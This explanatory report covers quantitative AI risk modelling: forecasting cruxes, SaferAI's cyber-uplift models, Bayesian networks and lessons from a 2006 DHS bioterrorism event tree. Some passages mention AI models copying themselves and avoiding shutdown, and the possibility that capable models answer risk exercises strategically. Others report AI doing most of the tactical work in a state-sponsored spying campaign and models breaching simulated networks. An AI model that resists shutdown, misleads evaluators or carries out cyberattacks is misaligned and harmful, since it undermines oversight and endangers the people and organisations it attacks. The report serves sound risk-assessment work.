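| Evaluators find that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.5% |
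| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 0% | 0% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 0% | 0% |

Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a shift among trusted peers would signal surprising new evidence. This is sensible, but the question does not identify the evidence that would persuade those peers, so an official would not know what to look for.

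The other cruxes follow from what each group assumed. The concerned participants expected AI to become powerful and mostly wondered whether anyone could make it safe, so they wanted news about safety research. If most experts came to agree on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2%. The median sceptic gave such a solution the same 5% chance as the concerned median, but would not change their estimate if it appeared. Sceptics doubted that AI would want to kill everyone or could do so, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments, so they wanted evidence such as lethal technologies or AI systems seizing power.

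A disagreement about pace underlies this. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Their estimates for a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Koçak and colleagues also found that podcast guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. But evidence from this decade can do little to test forecasts about the 22nd century and beyond.

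Participants mostly answered by imagining the whole world in which an event had happened. A law that requires testing might reduce the risk, but its passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough for Congress to act. These two effects can cancel out, so a policy that scores zero may still be useful, and an official can't read the table as a ranking of policies.

### How far the best question would close the gap

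Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each question would narrow the disagreement in each of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median pair, whom the report calls Blake (the sceptic) and Yael (the concerned participant), gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart.

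| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| After a yes | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a no | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The researchers pooled these into 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is 1 point less than before. The researchers report a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap. Their figure differs because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

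Even this reduction depends on whose probability of a yes is right. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Blake hardly moves and Yael's possible estimates must average back to 22.9%. The gap is expected to shrink only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does. A no narrows the gap by making Yael less worried, not by moving both toward the middle, and a yes widens it.

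Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. After a yes, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median concerned participant's would be 25%. Some concerned participants would find a yes reassuring, since it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

The concerned group's best question, whether the five safety researchers will halve their estimates, would probably widen the disagreement. The researchers most likely won't, which would make the concerned participants more worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

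### What has happened since

One near-term question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. By late 2026, AI had solved open problems in mathematics, but both groups had predicted that this would barely change their risk estimates. The median estimate was 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics if AI solved such problems, compared with about 24% and 0.10% if it did not.

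The METR question may take longer to resolve. It could resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until the end of 2030, and a no accounts for most of the expected convergence. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to the participants once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would.

People find conditional forecasts hard, so their answers may be unreliable. The superforecasters' first answers often implied that an event and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all, which is impossible. Longer thought can also reverse an answer. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant's estimate rose to 37% if AI caused a series of increasingly deadly disasters. In an hour-long forecast on a question with the same title, it fell to 17%, although the wording may have differed.

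Better data would be hard to collect. Experts were happy to suggest questions but much less willing to score them, since each score takes two careful forecasts. They also had little incentive to be accurate. Interviewees could earn $1,000 for a question that others judged informative, but nobody can reward them for accurate forecasts about 2100. Because nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were specialists, neither study can separate the effect of their opinions from that of their training. McCaslin and colleagues add that there is little evidence that such long-range forecasts are accurate.

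### Whether evidence can settle the policy dispute

These results give reason to doubt that a few more years of evidence will bring the two sides together. No single question the groups found would close more than about a twentieth of the median pair's gap by 2030. Several surprises together might do more, but the groups did not estimate combinations. The experts in the conditional trees study found questions about 2050 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those about 2030, but governments will have to make many decisions about AI before 2050.

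However, people can agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. In the worked example, an official who would pay for a safeguard at any risk above 3% should buy it whether the estimate is 5%, 10% or 20%. The question scores 8%, but its answer would not change that official's decision. It would determine whether an official with a 15% threshold should buy the safeguard.

Some sceptics gave estimates well above their own thresholds. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. The median sceptic also gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the median concerned participant. Either figure could justify cheap measures, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. A long pause in AI development would cost far more, and someone might reasonably support it at 32% but not at 1%.

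## Models that link AI capability tests to expected harm

In the adversarial collaboration, participants had to predict how a test of AI systems by 2030 would change their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Tests are easier to link to harms that already happen every year, such as ransom attacks on companies, and some researchers have tried to estimate this link in dollars. Developers routinely test their systems for dangerous abilities, but a test score alone is not enough to estimate the likely damage, which also depends on how many criminals use the system, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues therefore use such scores as inputs to a risk model.

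### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, published a full method in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the harm from one type of attack as

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

This is the formula from the hospital example, with the frequency of attempts split into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. AI might enable criminals who could not have mounted such an attack before, or it might let existing ones attack more often, and experts can judge these effects separately.

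The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The team's categories allow 560 combinations, so analysts keep a few that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and break the probability of success into the stages an attacker has to complete.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
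4. Choose a test of AI abilities to serve as an indicator for each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task in that test. The difference from the baseline is the uplift, meaning the increase in an attacker's chance, scale or damage that comes from using AI.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Modest uplift in each factor can combine into a large overall increase. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten criminal groups each mount four campaigns a year against hospitals, giving the 40 campaigns and $5.6 million of the earlier example, and that AI then raises every factor by 30%.

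| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 13 |
| Campaigns per group per year | 4 | 5.2 |
| Probability of success | 7% | 9.1% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.6 million |
| **Expected harm per year** | $5.6 million | $16 million |

An official who looked at any one row might not worry, but 1.3⁴ is 2.86, so the expected harm nearly triples.

The success probabilities of an attack's stages multiply in the same way. If an attack has four stages and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If AI raises each stage to 60%, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time. AI makes the most difference at stages where attackers used to fail often. It could make a stage that succeeds 10% of the time up to ten times as likely to succeed, but it could make one that already succeeds 85% of the time at most 1.18 times as likely. The SaferAI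 team therefore did not ask its experts about stages with a baseline success rate above 85%.

Dividing an attack into smaller stages makes each stage easier to estimate and to match with a test, but it creates two problems. An expert who judges a large stage as a whole will allow for routes that nobody has listed, and this allowance disappears when the analyst lists the routes one by one. Two experts may also imagine different attacks when they judge the same small stage, so their combined figures may not correspond to any attack that could happen.

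The team based the baselines on crime statistics, incident reports and past cases, and then had a specialist review each model. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a good reviewer will catch serious errors, although the test involved only one person.

### Nine models of cyber risk

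*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from amateurs sending phishing emails to the most capable state agencies spying on governments and defence companies. The other seven cover data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

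The team considered about two dozen benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Both are fairly realistic, and leading AI systems were still far from solving all their tasks. But neither tests whether an AI system can deceive people, which is most of what phishing involves. The team had to assume that an AI system's skill with software gives some indication of its skill at deception, and they list this assumption among the models' limitations.

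Experts who know both AI and cybersecurity are scarce. The team invited 43, and the nine who accepted covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert estimated the scenario's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a plausible range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and estimated everything again. One such model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

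Even so, some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities was greater for more capable AI systems.

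For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and answer the same kind of question. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. To see how far they could trust this method, the team also ran it on the scenario the nine people had covered.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Three of the four factors are quantities, so these gaps multiply. If two of them are 70% too low, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of what it should be, an elevenfold error. Murray and colleagues indeed found that the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

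The human experts were not necessarily right. The simulated experts reasonably doubted that an AI system that wins hacking competitions would be equally useful in a real attack. But they sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one, even though they had been told that the more capable system could do everything the other could. They also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because one language model played all five.

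Each run of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert, which avoids the mixing of answers that distorted Bates's results.

### Where the risk rose and where it appeared to fall

The expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers used AI systems as capable as the best of October 2025. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, the scenario for which the benchmarks were least relevant. The estimated harm was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI system that solves every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

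In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, the risk appeared to fall. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers or mislead them. The other cause was an artefact of how they gave their ranges. For quantities, the team calculated the mean of each estimate as

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

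Suppose the baseline damage from an attack has a best guess of $2 million and a range of $1 million to $21 million. The mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 21) / 6, or $5 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI will make the damage worse raises the best guess to $3 million but gives a range of only $2 million to $4 million. The mean then falls by 40%, to $3 million, although the expert predicted an increase. The simulated experts often gave narrow, symmetrical ranges where the baseline had a long tail. The same artefact lowered some factors in other scenarios, so the increases there may be too small.

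A later report of AI-assisted spying also counts against the apparent fall for espionage. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a campaign by a state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Capable attackers evidently found AI worth using, although one campaign does not show how much it improved their chances.

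Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think comparisons, such as which threat to deal with first, are more useful. This is sensible, but the simulated experts can distort comparisons too, because they gave lower figures than people for quantities but not for probabilities. If the people were right, the eight simulated scenarios understate the danger from more frequent attacks relative to that from more successful ones. An official who used them to decide between deterring attackers and strengthening defences could then make the wrong choice.

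### How quickly the inputs aged

The "current" AI system in these models solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks, which was the state of the art in October 2025. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. By December two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they did so without human help in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical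 fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. This makes the result easier to compare with SaferAI's risk models, which also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the AI a head start, so 12 successes out of 12 does not mean that an attack on a real company would always work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that one of the same models consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two tests would give an analyst very different probabilities of success to use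 in a risk model.

Some of the reasoning behind SaferAI's numbers is clearly out of date. In the scenario about sabotage of large infrastructure, the simulated experts consistently assumed that AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated attacks. To allow for progress in AI, the team also had its experts estimate the uplift from systems that did not exist yet, so an analyst can change the level of AI ability without repeating the whole study.

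The AI systems of December 2026 are probably much closer to the top of that scale than to the October 2025 level, and the estimates are least reliable near the top. The human and simulated experts' estimates differed more on harder tasks, and the human experts were most uncertain about the hardest ones. Once an AI system solves every task, the scale can't measure further progress, so the analysts have to find harder tests and ask the experts again.

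As more criminals use AI, often without anyone noticing, it also becomes harder to estimate the baseline of how they would have done without it.

### Two other methods

Jackson and colleagues began with the thresholds at which AI developers promise to add safeguards or restrict a system. Most of these are yes-or-no cut-offs that depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few are more precise. For example, the company Magic based its threshold partly on a tenfold drop in the cost to an expert of carrying out certain serious attacks.

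Many developers also compare a new system with earlier AI systems rather than with a world without AI. The risk can then grow indefinitely without crossing a threshold. For example, a developer might promise to act if a new system raises expected harm by more than 50% over the previous one. If each system raises it by 30%, four in a row will stay below the threshold, although expected harm will have nearly tripled.

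As an alternative, they propose a Bayesian network that estimates the probability of each level of risk, from low to intolerable. Its variables could include how good the AI system is at a task, how skilled its users are and which defences are in place. Analysts would start with expert estimates and update them as test results and reports of real attacks came in. They can do this by treating an expert's opinion as if it came from a set of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that a mail filter misses 20% of AI-written emails, and the analysts give this opinion the weight of ten observations, two of them misses. If the filter then misses 10 of 20 emails in a test, the new estimate is (2 + 10) / (10 + 20), or 40%. If they had given the opinion the weight of 100 observations, the estimate would have risen only to 25%.

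SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but much simpler ones, in which each stage of an attack depends only on the stage before it and on the AI system's test result. An analyst can use them to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not to reason backwards from one stage to another. The fuller network that Jackson and colleagues propose would let an analyst start from an observed attack and work out which causes had become more likely.

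These networks require many estimates. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three others of the same kind needs 8 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. The proposal uses phishing as an illustration but does not set a threshold. It treats how much risk is intolerable as a question for society that statistics can't answer.

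Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, focus more on finding the dangers. Their workbook takes assessors through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it can do where people use it, and the parts of society it could harm. Assessors consider what might go wrong because the system is good or bad at something. They then trace how each danger could lead to harm, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

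To estimate how likely a scenario is, they suggest multiplying three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if there is misuse).

If these are 90%, 20% and 5%, multiplying them gives 0.9%. Assessors place the scenario in one of ten levels that combine its likelihood and severity, rather than reporting this figure. The levels are coarse and span orders of magnitude, so two assessors can disagree substantially about the inputs and still choose the same level.

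Coarse levels suit poor data, but they can hide real changes. Suppose one level covers damage of $1 million to $10 million a year and the next covers $10 million to $100 million. The rise from $5.6 million to $16 million in the hospital example would move the assessment up a level. A rise from $2 million to $5.7 million would leave it unchanged, even though the harm nearly tripled in both cases.

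Assessors can combine these methods. They could use the workbook to find dangers that nobody had thought of, although Murray and colleagues warn that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They could then estimate the damage from the most important scenarios with SaferAI's method, or build a network to monitor how close an AI system is to a threshold.

### What the 2026 workshop left unresolved

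In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on the workshop where 22 experts discussed such models. Developers of each of the three methods helped write the report, so many of its criticisms concern their own work.

The factors in a model tend to rise together, and accounting for this is an unsolved problem. An AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Most models treat the factors as independent because the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. Leaving these links out makes the estimate of expected harm too low, as the missing covariances did in the Analytica model.

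SaferAI's models capture some of the links between estimates, because the estimates for different stages all depend on the abilities of the same AI system. They leave out other links, such as the likely increase in the number of criminals who attempt an attack once it becomes easier. Adding every link may not help, because analysts would have to guess how strong each one is, and those guesses could add more uncertainty than they remove.

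The set of scenarios is also never complete, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. This matters most to a regulator who has to certify that something is safe. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $1 billion a year for damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. If nine scenarios added up to $1.2 billion and the estimates were sound, the regulator could conclude that the damage was over the limit. But a total of $600 million would not be enough to conclude that it was under the limit, because the missing scenarios might add more than $400 million.

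SaferAI's models probably miss rare disasters even within their nine scenarios. The experts estimated average damage, and very rare, very costly attacks are hard to account for in an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such attacks separately.

Most of the models also leave out new action by defenders, who respond both during an attack and over the following months. After the December test, for example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called on organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). If organisations improve their defences, attacks will succeed less often than these models predict. The SaferAI team left out such responses because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would.

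Analysts could add defenders' responses to a model, simulate attackers and defenders who react to each other, or replace their models often. The workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up. They generally agreed that a major event, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, should prompt an update even if none is scheduled. By that standard, SaferAI's October 2025 figures were due for revision by April 2026.

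### How to check a model of something that has not happened

Nobody can compare a model of AI catastrophe with decades of records, as insurers can with a flood model. The models are also meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop did not settle what standard of proof would be good enough.

The problem is less severe for ordinary cybercrime, which causes losses every year. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage tenfold and losses barely change, Murray and colleagues would count this as strong evidence against the model. A vague prediction of "significant" damage could not be disproved this way. Comparing predicted and actual losses is difficult in practice, because victims often keep attacks secret, published estimates of losses vary widely, and investigators rarely record whether the attacker used AI.

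Analysts can also check parts of a model. In an uplift study, researchers give novices an AI system and measure how much better they do at a task. An analyst could compare the result with the experts' estimate for the same task before adding that estimate to the model. Other checks concern only the model itself. If a large change in one input hardly affects the model's output, an error in that input matters less. If the most important factor stays the same whichever experts provide the estimates, the model is stable, though it can still be wrong if all the experts share a mistaken assumption.

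Simulated experts make this more likely because they are the same kind of system as the one whose danger they are estimating. Jackson and colleagues warn that simulated experts' answers may reflect biases from their training, and that more capable systems might recognize such an exercise and answer strategically. The simulated experts in SaferAI's study gave lower estimates of the danger than people did. Nothing in the study suggests this was deliberate, and their doubts about hacking competitions are a simpler explanation. But without real outcomes for comparison, it would be hard to tell an honest low estimate from a biased one.

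The practical case for using simulated experts is still strong, because nine models with several levels of AI ability need thousands of estimates, far more than the few available experts could supply. The participants did not want to rule simulated experts out, but several were concerned about how little evidence there is that they work. Policymakers may also distrust an estimate from an AI system even if it is as accurate as a person's.

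### Why several rough models may be better than one

Workshop participants nearly agreed that the field needs several models. A regulator needs a model that makes the threshold clear to judge whether an AI system has crossed it, and a model that represents the causes of harm accurately to judge which safeguard would help most. Using a single model for both questions may distort both answers.

Comparing several models of the same risk can also show how far a conclusion depends on any one model's assumptions. Weather forecasters combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no such record, so analysts have less evidence for choosing weights. They can still look for conclusions that hold in every model. Jackson and colleagues argue that if two models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, the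 shared ranking may matter more for a decision than the accuracy of either estimate.

Here is an invented example, with the expected damage per year from attacks on a country's hospitals:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | $50 million | $900 million |
| Staff training | $45 million | $850 million |
| Better mail filters | $35 million | $700 million |
| Offline backups | $20 million | $400 million |

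The totals differ by a factor of 18, but both models rank offline backups first. If the three safeguards cost the same and the health ministry has already decided to pay for one, it should choose backups. But if backups cost $100 million a year, the ministry also has to know whether they are worth buying, which the ranking doesn't show. They would save $30 million a year according to Model A and $500 million according to Model B.

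Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share inputs. Two models that both rely on Cybench and simulated experts are likely to make the same mistakes. Their independence depends partly on who builds them. Some participants wanted AI developers to produce basic models and outside evaluators to challenge them with independent information. Others were drawn to a central body, like the UN's climate panel, that would compare models from many groups. The report also warns against letting the same organisation work for a developer and later audit it.

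## What happened to event trees in biosecurity policy

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished a very large event tree of biological weapons attacks. Its makers faced the same difficulties as people who model AI risk: few past cases, heavy reliance on expert judgement, and opponents who adapt. Two years later, a committee of outside scientists told DHS not to base decisions on the tree.

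### How the 2006 assessment worked

In April 2004 President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, on biodefence. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), it told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, to help the government prioritise research, planning and preparations. The department hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, which adapted the method from nuclear safety. Battelle's briefing slides, which DHS (2008) published, call this translation "in general straightforward".

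The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* lists the tree's 17 stages in order. The first is how often terrorists attempt an attack. They then choose one of eight types of target and one of 28 biological agents, and decide how to release it. Later stages cover obtaining, producing and transporting the agent. The authorities may stop the plot at four of the stages, and the tree's last two stages cover repeat attacks and detection. Separate models then estimate the deaths resulting from each path.

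The analysts solved the tree for one agent at a time, and the largest of these trees still had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. One that would kill 50,000 people adds 50,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.000005 expected deaths to that agent's total.

Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' choices. They gave an expected value and a range for each branch, and a Monte Carlo simulation drew 500 complete sets of probabilities for each biological agent. The reviewers understood that most of the experts worked for Battelle, but the department says intelligence analysts judged what terrorists would do.

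The main result was a chart that ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths, because officials had asked for a priority order. The department also used the model to explore which discoveries and medical countermeasures might lower the risk most.

### What the reviewers criticized

At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticized mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data, and the way the tree represented terrorists. In a written reply to a draft, DHS (2008) accepted many of the suggestions but rejected the overall conclusion.

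The clearest mathematical mistake concerned repeat attacks. Suppose one attack has succeeded, each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the group continues until the authorities stop it. The expected number of successful attacks is then

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

If λ is 0.9, the correct figure is 10 attacks, but the department's formula, 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², gives 1.25. When the committee pointed out the error, Battelle offered 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which gives 91.

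The department admitted the error but said it had no effect on the results. The error changed the estimated frequency of attacks without changing how the agents ranked, so it cancelled out when the analysts divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents. This is a good defence of the ranking, but it works only because the assessment gave no absolute figures.

The committee objected to that division too. It pointed out that if the United States developed cheap detectors and better quarantine procedures that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, no number in the chart would change. The department answered that its users at the White House had wanted relative risks, and that it could easily restore the absolute ones. But the relative figures could not help anyone decide how much to spend on biodefence as a whole. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly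 complained that the department's process did not show how bioterrorism compared with other threats.

A ranking of agents by risk can mislead officials even when they are choosing between biodefence programmes. Suppose the top agent accounts for 20% of the risk and five lower-ranked agents account for 8% each. A cheap measure that works against all five could remove twice as much risk as a perfect vaccine against the top agent, but an official who followed the ranking would fund the vaccine.

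The reviewers also wanted a single probability for each branch instead of a range, since the mean is enough to calculate expected deaths. The department replied that without ranges, its leaders would have treated the ranking of the 28 agents as certain. That is a good reason to keep the ranges, which show how easily two agents could swap ranks.

The department had a stronger case on the charge of excessive detail. The committee criticized a model of how infections spread, which followed so many routes of transmission that nobody had the data to fill it in. The department said this model was a proposal for the 2008 edition, and that the 2006 assessment had used a model of this type for only six of the 28 agents. It also complained that the committee had ignored most of its work on consequences, including 1,800 pages of electronic appendices.

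The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* advised against using the assessment for any decision until the department had corrected the faults, with oversight from an independent technical panel. It also advised against the government's plan to extend the method to chemical and radioactive weapons. The department was surprised, because the interim report by the same National Research Council committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it had not seen the full assessment at the time of the interim report. The department's records showed that it had sent copies to the chairman and another leading member months before that report came out.

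### When attackers can choose

The committee's most important objection was that the tree modeled terrorists like earthquakes or failing pumps. If new research showed that an agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the tree's estimate of deaths would rise, but its probability that terrorists choose that agent would not change.

Parnell and colleagues, who all served on the committee, compare this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as weapons, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This goes slightly too far, because a tree with hundreds of thousands of paths has to give most of them tiny probabilities, and their sum can still be large. The problem is that nobody calculated which paths would best serve the attackers'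 aims.

The department replied that its analysts had done this in their heads, using what they knew about terrorists' aims and past attempts when they estimated the probabilities. One committee member had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. It is a reasonable way to estimate the risk under current defences. But to estimate the effect of a new defence, an official has to change the tree, and the analysts' old probabilities don't account for how terrorists would respond to the change.

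In a hypothetical example, attackers will strike either a stadium, where they would kill 100 people, or a station, where they would kill 80. Experts estimate a 60% chance of an attack on the stadium and a 40% chance of one on the station, so the expected toll is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92 deaths. The city has enough guards to stop every attack at one site or half of all attacks at each.

| Where the guards go | Expected deaths, fixed probabilities | Expected deaths, attackers choose the deadlier target |
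|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 92 | 100 |
| All at the stadium | 32 | 80 |
| All at the station | 60 | 100 |
| Half at each | 46 | 50 |

With fixed probabilities, guarding the stadium removes the stadium's whole share of the risk and saves 60 lives. If the attackers see the guards and go to the station instead, guarding the stadium saves only 20.

The ranking of the options also changes. Under the fixed tree, the best option is to send all the guards to the stadium, but if attackers can choose their target, it is much better to divide the guards. The best division sends five ninths of them to the stadium. The expected toll is then about 44 deaths at either place, so the attackers gain nothing by switching. A risk tree can often rank options correctly with poor numbers, but not if it leaves out how attackers respond to the defence.

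Banks, a statistician on the committee, adds in the talk *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)* that organisations that protect only themselves have a perverse incentive to be merely the second softest target. Spending just enough to divert attackers to another target protects the organisation but does little for the country.

### Trees in which the attacker decides

Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, proposed turning the event tree into a decision tree, in four steps:

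1. Wherever terrorists make a choice, replace the probabilities with a decision to take the branch that does the most expected damage.
2. Give each remaining chance event one probability instead of a range.
3. Delete the stages for how often terrorists attack and whether they attack again.
4. Use a simple model of the consequences at the end of each path.

An analyst solves such a tree backwards from its ends, averaging over the branches at each chance event and taking the highest value at each terrorist's decision. With half the guards at each place, an attack on the stadium has an even chance of killing 100 people or nobody, an average of 50 deaths, and an attack on the station kills 40 on average. The attackers choose the stadium, so the value of the whole tree is 50. Experts no longer have to supply the probability that terrorists choose a given target, because the analyst calculates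 it from the tree.

Another proposal adds the government's decisions. The government first picks a set of defences *d*, the attackers see it and pick an attack *a*, and the government then responds with whatever measures *m* its earlier investments allow. If D is the damage before any response and M is the part that the response prevents, the government looks for

min over *d* of max over *a* of min over *m* of [D(*d*, *a*) − M(*d*, *a*, *m*)].

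In other words, it chooses the defences whose worst case is least bad. The committee called this very conservative, and good management.

The department considered it unrealistic. It argued that even the US government, after years of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict what a biological attack would do, so terrorists could hardly know which early choices would end in the most deaths. A proper model would need the damage they *expect* to cause, and nobody had data on that. This is a fair objection to the extreme case, but fixed probabilities can mislead even when attackers are imperfectly informed. In the stadium example, suppose a share *s* of the people who would have attacked the stadium switch to the station, and the rest run into the guards. The expected toll is then 32 + 48*s*. Dividing the guards equally gives 46, which is better once *s* is above about 29%.

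Banks describes an exercise that used both approaches, in which the preferred policy depended largely on how the analysts modeled the attacker. During the smallpox scare of 2002 and 2003, analysts at the Food and Drug Administration compared four policies, ranging from only stockpiling vaccine to vaccinating nearly everyone. They simulated 100 tables of possible costs. When they picked the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, mass vaccination won most often, 39 times. When they picked the one with the lowest expected cost, using rough estimates of how likely an attack was under each policy, stockpiling won 99 times. With higher estimates of the chance of an attack, stockpiling vaccine and vaccinating emergency workers won most often.

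The exercise also shows a middle way, because its attack probabilities changed with the defence. The chance of no attack was 95% if the country only stockpiled vaccine and 99% if it vaccinated everyone. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, two risk analysts whom the department consulted, recommended something similar. They defended event trees for estimating terrorism risk under current defences, but wrote that analysts must reassess the probabilities after any new defence. They also asked seven prominent risk experts, of whom five agreed that such trees were useful and two wanted to supplement them with other methods. In their letter, which DHS attached to its reply, Ezell and von Winterfeldt acknowledge that these experts did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment. The answers therefore support event trees in general more than they support that assessment.

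### What changed afterwards

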